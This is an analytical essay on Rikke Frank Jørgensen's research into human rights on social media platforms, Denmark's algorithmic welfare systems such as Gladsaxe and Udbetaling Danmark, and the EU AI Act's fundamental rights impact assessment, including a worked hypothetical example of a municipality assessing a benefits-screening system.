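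The article draws on an analysis of Danish Facebook users' attitudes to public debate on the site. The Institute had already surveyed 2,305 Danish users for *Democratic participation on social media*. Such surveys can show how people experience arguments on Facebook and whether the tone puts them off, but not whether Facebook removes the right posts, so the article's case against the EU's approach has to rest mainly on its legal analysis.

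### How large is the gap?

Jørgensen mainly argues that public life has moved into privately run spaces where human rights law protects people too little. Under the law in 2019, she was largely right about speech. As Jørgensen (2021) notes in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Social Media Platforms*, companies had no binding duty to keep lawful posts online. Privacy was better protected, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to companies as well as public authorities.

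It is less clear that the lack of a right against a private company is a gap, since nobody has a general right to be printed in a newspaper. Jørgensen answers that newspapers worked under media law and were only one outlet among many, alongside civic associations, party papers and people handing out pamphlets. The big platforms are also hard to leave, because users' contacts and years of their history are there. Her argument therefore depends on a platform's size and its users' dependence on it, which makes it strong for Facebook but weak for a small discussion forum, whose members can go elsewhere.

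In *Oikeuksien ongelmat alustojen aikakaudella*, the Finnish reviewer Minna Aslama Horowitz thought the book was timely and an excellent textbook, but that several chapters never explain what human rights mean in the situations they discuss. This is a serious criticism, because evidence that a platform is powerful does not show that a right has gone unprotected unless the author says which right and what the company or state should have done. Jørgensen's own chapter does better because it assesses the companies against the Guiding Principles.

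Horowitz also objected that the book is mostly about the rights of people in rich countries, when about 40 percent of the world was still offline. She argued that the worst harm can happen where internet access is limited and Facebook dominates, citing the violence against ethnic minorities in Myanmar and Sri Lanka. Horowitz thought the book was stronger on problems than on solutions. In a 2020 interview with APC, Jørgensen said she had aimed to point out the challenges. She also repeated her point about neglected rights, adding workers' rights and discrimination by automated systems, and said that the technology itself did not require an economy built on surveillance.

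In the 2021 essay, written after Twitter banned Donald Trump, she argued that companies should moderate posts by the human rights standards that bind states, as the UN's expert on free expression had recommended. Under those standards, companies' rules should be clear enough for users to predict what will be removed, and each restriction should be as narrow as possible and serve an aim that human rights law accepts. This would give companies working in many countries a common standard, which they could cite against governments that demand censorship.

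Those standards do not fully fit companies. *But Facebook's Not a Country*, an article in a Yale law journal, notes that international law was written for governments, which may restrict speech to protect national security, while companies have no national security to protect. It proposes to keep using the law but reinterpret it for companies. *What we can and cannot expect from the exercise of public functions* is more sceptical about treating platforms like states. It accepts that governments should regulate platforms, but insists that the duty to secure human rights falls mainly on states, which cannot pass it on to companies through moderation rules.

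Jørgensen shares that last worry. Germany's Network Enforcement Law (NetzDG) threatened companies with large fines if they failed to remove unlawful posts quickly. She argued that this encouraged them to delete lawful posts too, since they had hours to decide cases that can take a court weeks or months. The sceptics are more convincing about what a platform may forbid, because a site for children or about gardening needs to remove a lot of speech that a state must allow. But it is reasonable to expect any large platform to have clear rules, give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals, whether or not it resembles a state.

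### The Digital Services Act

The EU made many of those demands law in the Digital Services Act of 2022. Platforms must explain their moderation rules clearly and give users reasons when they remove a post or limit its reach. Users of all but the smallest platforms can complain to the company and then take the dispute to an independent body. That body's decision is not binding, and users can still go to court.

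Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year how their design, recommendation systems and own rules may harm fundamental rights. They must reduce serious risks and pay for an independent audit. Such self-assessment is close to what Jørgensen found missing in her interviews, where employees looked for threats to human rights almost entirely outside the company. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for failing to comply.

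The gap is narrower as a result, but companies still decide which lawful speech to allow. They must enforce those decisions with "due regard" to fundamental rights, and regulators and courts must decide much of what that phrase requires. The largest platforms also write the first assessment of their own risks. The act bans only some forms of advertising based on personal data, such as advertisements that target children by profiling them.

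The act may also strengthen the cooperation between companies and governments that Jørgensen criticised in 2016. *Platforms, Online Surveillance, and the European Union* argues that it gives companies and governments more capacity for surveillance and risks new restrictions on expression and private life. Better complaint procedures do more for users whose posts have been removed than for people who keep quiet because they expect to be watched. The act covers services offered in the EU, so it gives no rights to a Facebook user in Myanmar.

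## Digital welfare and AI regulation, 2020–2026

After the book on platforms, Jørgensen turned to studying public authorities. They had begun to analyse personal data in much the same way as Google and Facebook, but they could also stop a family's benefits or open a child welfare case. *Information, Communication & Society* published her study of Denmark as a "digital welfare state" in 2021. That year, the Danish Institute for Human Rights also began *Digital welfare*, a research project on the subject with no end date.

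Jørgensen uses "digital welfare state" to mean a state whose authorities use technology across public services such as social protection, education and health care. The study covers Danish digitalisation strategies, especially the government's 2019 AI strategy, and two cases: a model for finding vulnerable children in the municipality of Gladsaxe, and the control of benefit payments at Udbetaling Danmark, an agency created in 2012 to streamline welfare payments. She asked whose interests the technology served, and borrowed Zuboff's idea of surveillance capitalism to see whether its logic had spread from companies to the state.

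### Gladsaxe and Udbetaling Danmark

The Institute's report *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler* ("When algorithms handle cases") describes how both systems worked (Akhtar, Thomsen and colleagues, 2021). Jørgensen co-edited the report and wrote part of it.

In mid-2017 Gladsaxe began building a model that would regularly go through data on every family with children in the municipality and estimate each child's risk of neglect or poor wellbeing. If the estimate passed a threshold, the model would alert a caseworker, who could decide whether to look into the family. The municipality picked 44 pieces of information that might be relevant, including the parents' employment history and citizenship, the family's language and the child's use of dental care.

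It chose a decision tree, a model that sorts people by asking one question after another. A computer works out the questions from past cases, and Gladsaxe had only 117 cases of vulnerable children under seven. Tests showed that the model would make too many mistakes, and the municipality stopped before settling the tree's final form. It had considered adding data from health visitors and the local drug and alcohol centre to improve accuracy. This is a common difficulty with such models, because the obvious cure for a poor prediction is to collect more sensitive data about everyone. (AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes the Gladsaxe model as a points system, but the Institute's account is more detailed.)

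Udbetaling Danmark's system did go into use. Its data unit, set up in 2014, combines public registers and searches them for people who may be receiving money they are not entitled to. In 2019 it used about 60 models. Most were simple lists of tests that staff had written, though the unit was adding more complex models based on machine learning. A model typically runs once a week and produces an *undringsliste*, roughly a list of cases to wonder about, with case numbers instead of names. Caseworkers choose which cases to open, must tell the people concerned, and then assess each case themselves.

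The agency argues that the models make its work more consistent, catch errors early and spare people unfounded enquiries. According to the Pulitzer Center, the unit had recovered €23.1 million in cases of wrongdoing, against an annual budget of €3.1 million, and the agency considers its use of data proportionate under European law. The recoveries show that the models find real overpayments, but not how many people the agency had to search to find them. Kayser-Bril (2020), in *In a quest to optimize welfare management, Denmark built a surveillance behemoth*, points out that the algorithms can access the data of millions of people, some of whom receive no benefits. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* later examined the same fraud controls and their effects on human rights.

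### A question of rights and power

Jørgensen concluded that both cases showed government built around the needs of the system instead of the person. She warned of "a public sector version of surveillance capitalism" unless politicians make it a clear goal to avoid one. DataEthics, a Danish think tank, reprinted the warning in *Risky Datafication in the State of Denmark* and called her paper brilliant. Jørgensen has sat on the think tank's advisory board since 2018.

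The comparison with Facebook is imperfect because the agency sells no advertising and a welfare state has to check that it pays the right people. Human rights law also binds a public authority directly, so the gap that Jørgensen found on the platforms does not exist here. But claimants cannot leave the state's system the way users can close a Facebook account, and a right to challenge a decision is of little use to someone who does not know what led to it. Her argument is strongest on this last point, that people find it harder to use their rights the more the state knows about them and the less they know about how it uses the information.

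Two cases, one of which never went into operation, cannot show how far Danish government as a whole has moved in this direction. The 2019 strategy mentioned human rights and ethics, but Jørgensen wrote that it remained to be seen whether the government would act on them.

The Institute's 2021 report made more specific proposals. Akhtar and colleagues wanted authorities to carry out an AI impact assessment early on and repeat it while the model was in use, whether the model decided cases alone or only advised a caseworker. Each assessment would have to give the model's legal basis, the reasons for using it and any alternatives, and authorities would publish at least an extract in a public register. They also recommended that authorities fully automate decisions only where the rules have unambiguous criteria, and that they explain the model's assessment of a person when giving reasons for a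 decision.

### What happened to the Danish trials

Between 2020 and 2022 the Danish state put 187 million kroner into 40 "signature projects" that tested AI in municipalities and regions. Jørgensen and Helene Friis Ratner, a researcher at Aarhus University, discuss the results in *Kunstig intelligens i velfærdssamfundet* ("Artificial intelligence in the welfare society"), an essay for a Danish inquiry into power and democracy. They report that only 24 projects had finished by spring 2024 and only eight had produced a system in use. Six of those did administrative work and two helped with planning. All 18 projects meant to help handle people's cases or treatment had closed or been delayed, often because they lacked a legal basis. Four Danish experiments with AI for vulnerable children had also closed or no longer ran on real cases.

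The essay suggests separating low-risk uses, such as sorting e-mail, from those that affect professional judgements about a person. It also explains that a caseworker normally acts on something in a family's own file, whereas a risk score allows the authority to act because other families with similar files had problems later, even if nothing has gone wrong in this family.

At the time, the digitalisation minister, Marie Bjerre, had named a single "red line" for public AI, that a human must make the decision. Ratner and Jørgensen doubt that this is enough, because a caseworker may trust the model too much, or trust it only when it confirms a first impression. Their doubt is reasonable, but caseworkers also have prejudices and bad days, so they may not decide better without a model. Testing this would require comparing their decisions with and without the model's advice.

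### Public roles

According to her CV from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Jørgensen served from 2021 to 2022 on a technology commission set up by the trade union Djøf, and joined the government's expert group on tech giants in 2022. In 2023 she became a member of the Data Ethics Council and of the supervisory board of the Danish Board of Technology.

Jørgensen became acting head of research at the Danish Institute for Human Rights at the end of December 2023, according to its *Management* page, after the previous head, Pernille Boye Koch, moved up to acting national director. She signed her March 2026 article as a senior researcher, so the acting post had probably ended by then. Her 2024 CV listed her roles in the expert group, the council and the supervisory board as current.

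These bodies take positions collectively, and those positions may not match Jørgensen's own. She does seem to agree with the Data Ethics Council's 2024 recommendation that staff, citizens, professional bodies and patient organisations should help judge when it is responsible to use AI systems, since she and Ratner cite it in support of their own argument.

### "Menneskerettigheder & AI"

Jørgensen wrote "Menneskerettigheder & AI" ("Human rights and AI") with Anja Møller Pedersen, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, for a March 2026 issue of the journal *Samfundsøkonomen* on AI and democracy. According to the editor's foreword, *Redaktionelt forord* (Just, 2026), the government's AI taskforce had by then proposed freeing up the equivalent of 30,000 full-time public posts by 2035.

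The article begins with the person affected by a decision. People seldom know what part AI played in it, and even those who do can hardly find out which criteria and data the system used. This undermines their ability to contest the decision, an ability the article regards as a cornerstone of human rights and legal protection.

They are right about the consequence but overstate how alike AI systems are. The Institute's 2021 report explained that people can follow a single decision tree fairly easily, while a "random forest", which combines the votes of many trees, is very hard to follow. Publishing one of Udbetaling Danmark's handwritten lists would solve the problem for a claimant who cannot see its criteria, but publishing a random forest might not help much.

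The authority may not understand the system either, because a private company usually built it. Jørgensen and Pedersen argue that power therefore moves from democratically controlled authorities to the companies that develop and run the technology, even where officials make the decisions and use AI only for advice. The biggest suppliers are often tech giants that already influence what people find in search engines and read in the news.

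Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies are expected to examine their effects on human rights, but the standard is voluntary. The EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act of 2024 make parts of that examination compulsory. Jørgensen had discussed this change in "Business and Human Rights: Minimizing Risks or Maximizing Rights?", a 2024 chapter written with Marya Akhtar and Pernille Boye Koch for *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Constitutionalism*. The 2026 article draws on the chapter for its point that EU law makes voluntary expectations binding, and for its account of the EU's wish to bring the tech giants under democratic control.

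Jørgensen and Pedersen call it extremely positive that the AI Act requires both public and private bodies to deal with the human rights consequences of AI. They expect this duty to influence developers as well, because customers will want systems that pass the fundamental rights impact assessment. But the duty applies to fewer organisations than parts of their article suggest. The Act requires an assessment only from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that screens job applicants with AI is using a high-risk system but does not have to carry out an assessment.

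They worry mainly about who weighs rights against other interests. In ordinary human rights law, this is largely the legislator's job. When the Danish parliament required phone companies to keep records, it decided that fighting crime justified the intrusion, and courts could review that choice. The AI Act instead requires the organisation using a system to identify and manage the risks to people's rights. Drawing on the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert, they call this "meta-regulation" because the law regulates how organisations handle rights without settling what those rights require in each case.

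They see a paradox in the EU trying to protect rights and democracy by moving the weighing of rights away from democratic institutions. Even if a company or municipality weighed rights as well as parliament does, they argue, its decision would have less democratic legitimacy. States remain answerable under the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, so protection now depends heavily on active supervisors and on people who complain. They do not conclude that the approach has failed, but write that it is too early to tell whether the drawbacks of its flexibility are too great.

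The article is about AI in today's public administration and does not discuss whether people could lose control of far more capable systems. Jørgensen has no known public statement on that question.

### A municipality assesses its own system

Suppose a municipality wants to buy an AI system that reads disability benefit claims and marks each one "likely entitled" or "doubtful", leaving the final decision to a caseworker. The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts strict conditions on a longer list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing who is entitled to essential public benefits. The municipality would therefore have to make an impact assessment before it starts using the system.

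Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, an organisation using the system first describes how and how often it will use it and who will be affected. It then identifies the risks of harm, using information from the supplier. Suppose that 1,000 people with valid claims apply each year, 900 of them native Danish speakers and 100 who speak Danish as a second language. If the supplier's tests show that the system wrongly marks 5 percent of valid claims from native speakers as doubtful, and 12 percent of those from second-language speakers, this would affect about 45 people in the first group and 12 in the second each year.

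The municipality then has to describe its human oversight and what it will do if things go wrong. It decides that a senior caseworker will read every doubtful claim and that this is enough. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an expert note for EU-funded researchers, likewise begins with planning, scoping and identifying risks, then moves on to analysing and managing them.

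Someone at the town hall has weighed the two error rates against faster processing and decided that the speed justifies a system more than twice as likely to question a valid claim if it comes from a second-language speaker, provided a senior caseworker checks the result. The Act sets no maximum difference in error rates between groups, so another municipality could cancel the purchase based on the same figures. Article 27 also doesn't require the municipality to explain why it needs AI or whether a less risky option would do, although the Institute had wanted both requirements in 2021.

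The municipality must send its results to the supervisory authority, but it does not need approval before switching the system on. A rejected claimant can ask what role AI played in the decision and complain to the authority. However, claimants see only their own cases, and the difference between 5 and 12 percent appears only when someone compares many cases, so the authority has to look for it without waiting for a complaint.

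The legislator still has a part in this, and the power to weigh rights has moved to the users of AI mainly where parliament has chosen not to use it. The ban on discrimination still applies, and the municipality still needs a legal basis for using people's data. Many of the Danish signature projects closed because they lacked a legal basis, which suggests that ordinary law can stop a system long before anyone fills in an AI impact assessment. Parliament could also pass stricter rules for its own authorities, for example by requiring an explicit law before they automate a type of decision.

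### Flexible rules and their delay

Jørgensen and Pedersen object to relying on flexible regulation without strong supervision, though they accept its advantages. There is a good case for leaving much of the assessment to the user of a system, because parliament cannot know the conditions in each office. A system that sorts benefit claims may be harmless where staff read everything and dangerous where they have four minutes per case. Detailed rules about a particular technique may also be out of date by the time they apply.

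Raposo (2026), by contrast, criticises the Act in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. The two criticisms are compatible, since an organisation can face a lot of paperwork and still be free to make the important choice as it likes. But they lead to different reforms. Cutting the paperwork would help the companies Raposo has in mind but leave the municipality's discretion unchanged, while a fixed limit on error rates would reduce that discretion and might also shorten the paperwork.

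The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also complains about suppliers in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It says that companies that develop AI have far too much freedom to pass liability on to those who use it, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks. The committee was writing about British law, but the invented municipality is in a similar position because it has to answer for error rates that it did not cause and that it learned of from the company selling the system.

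In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments keep the Act's core requirements but give organisations more time to prepare for the high-risk rules, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026). Most of the Act's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but those for high-risk uses such as benefit decisions now start on 2 December 2027, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) sets out. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, and by October 2026 only one of those for high-risk systems had been published. The European Commission has been preparing guidelines with a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment.

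Raposo thinks the delay only allows more time and does not fix the Act's problems. The delay also postpones the new protection for people who claim benefits, while the Danish government presses ahead with AI. There is already some evidence of how well self-assessment works, because data protection law requires an impact assessment when an authority's use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In October 2023 the Danish data protection authority found that about a quarter of public authorities used AI, and that they were doing too few of these assessments before using it.
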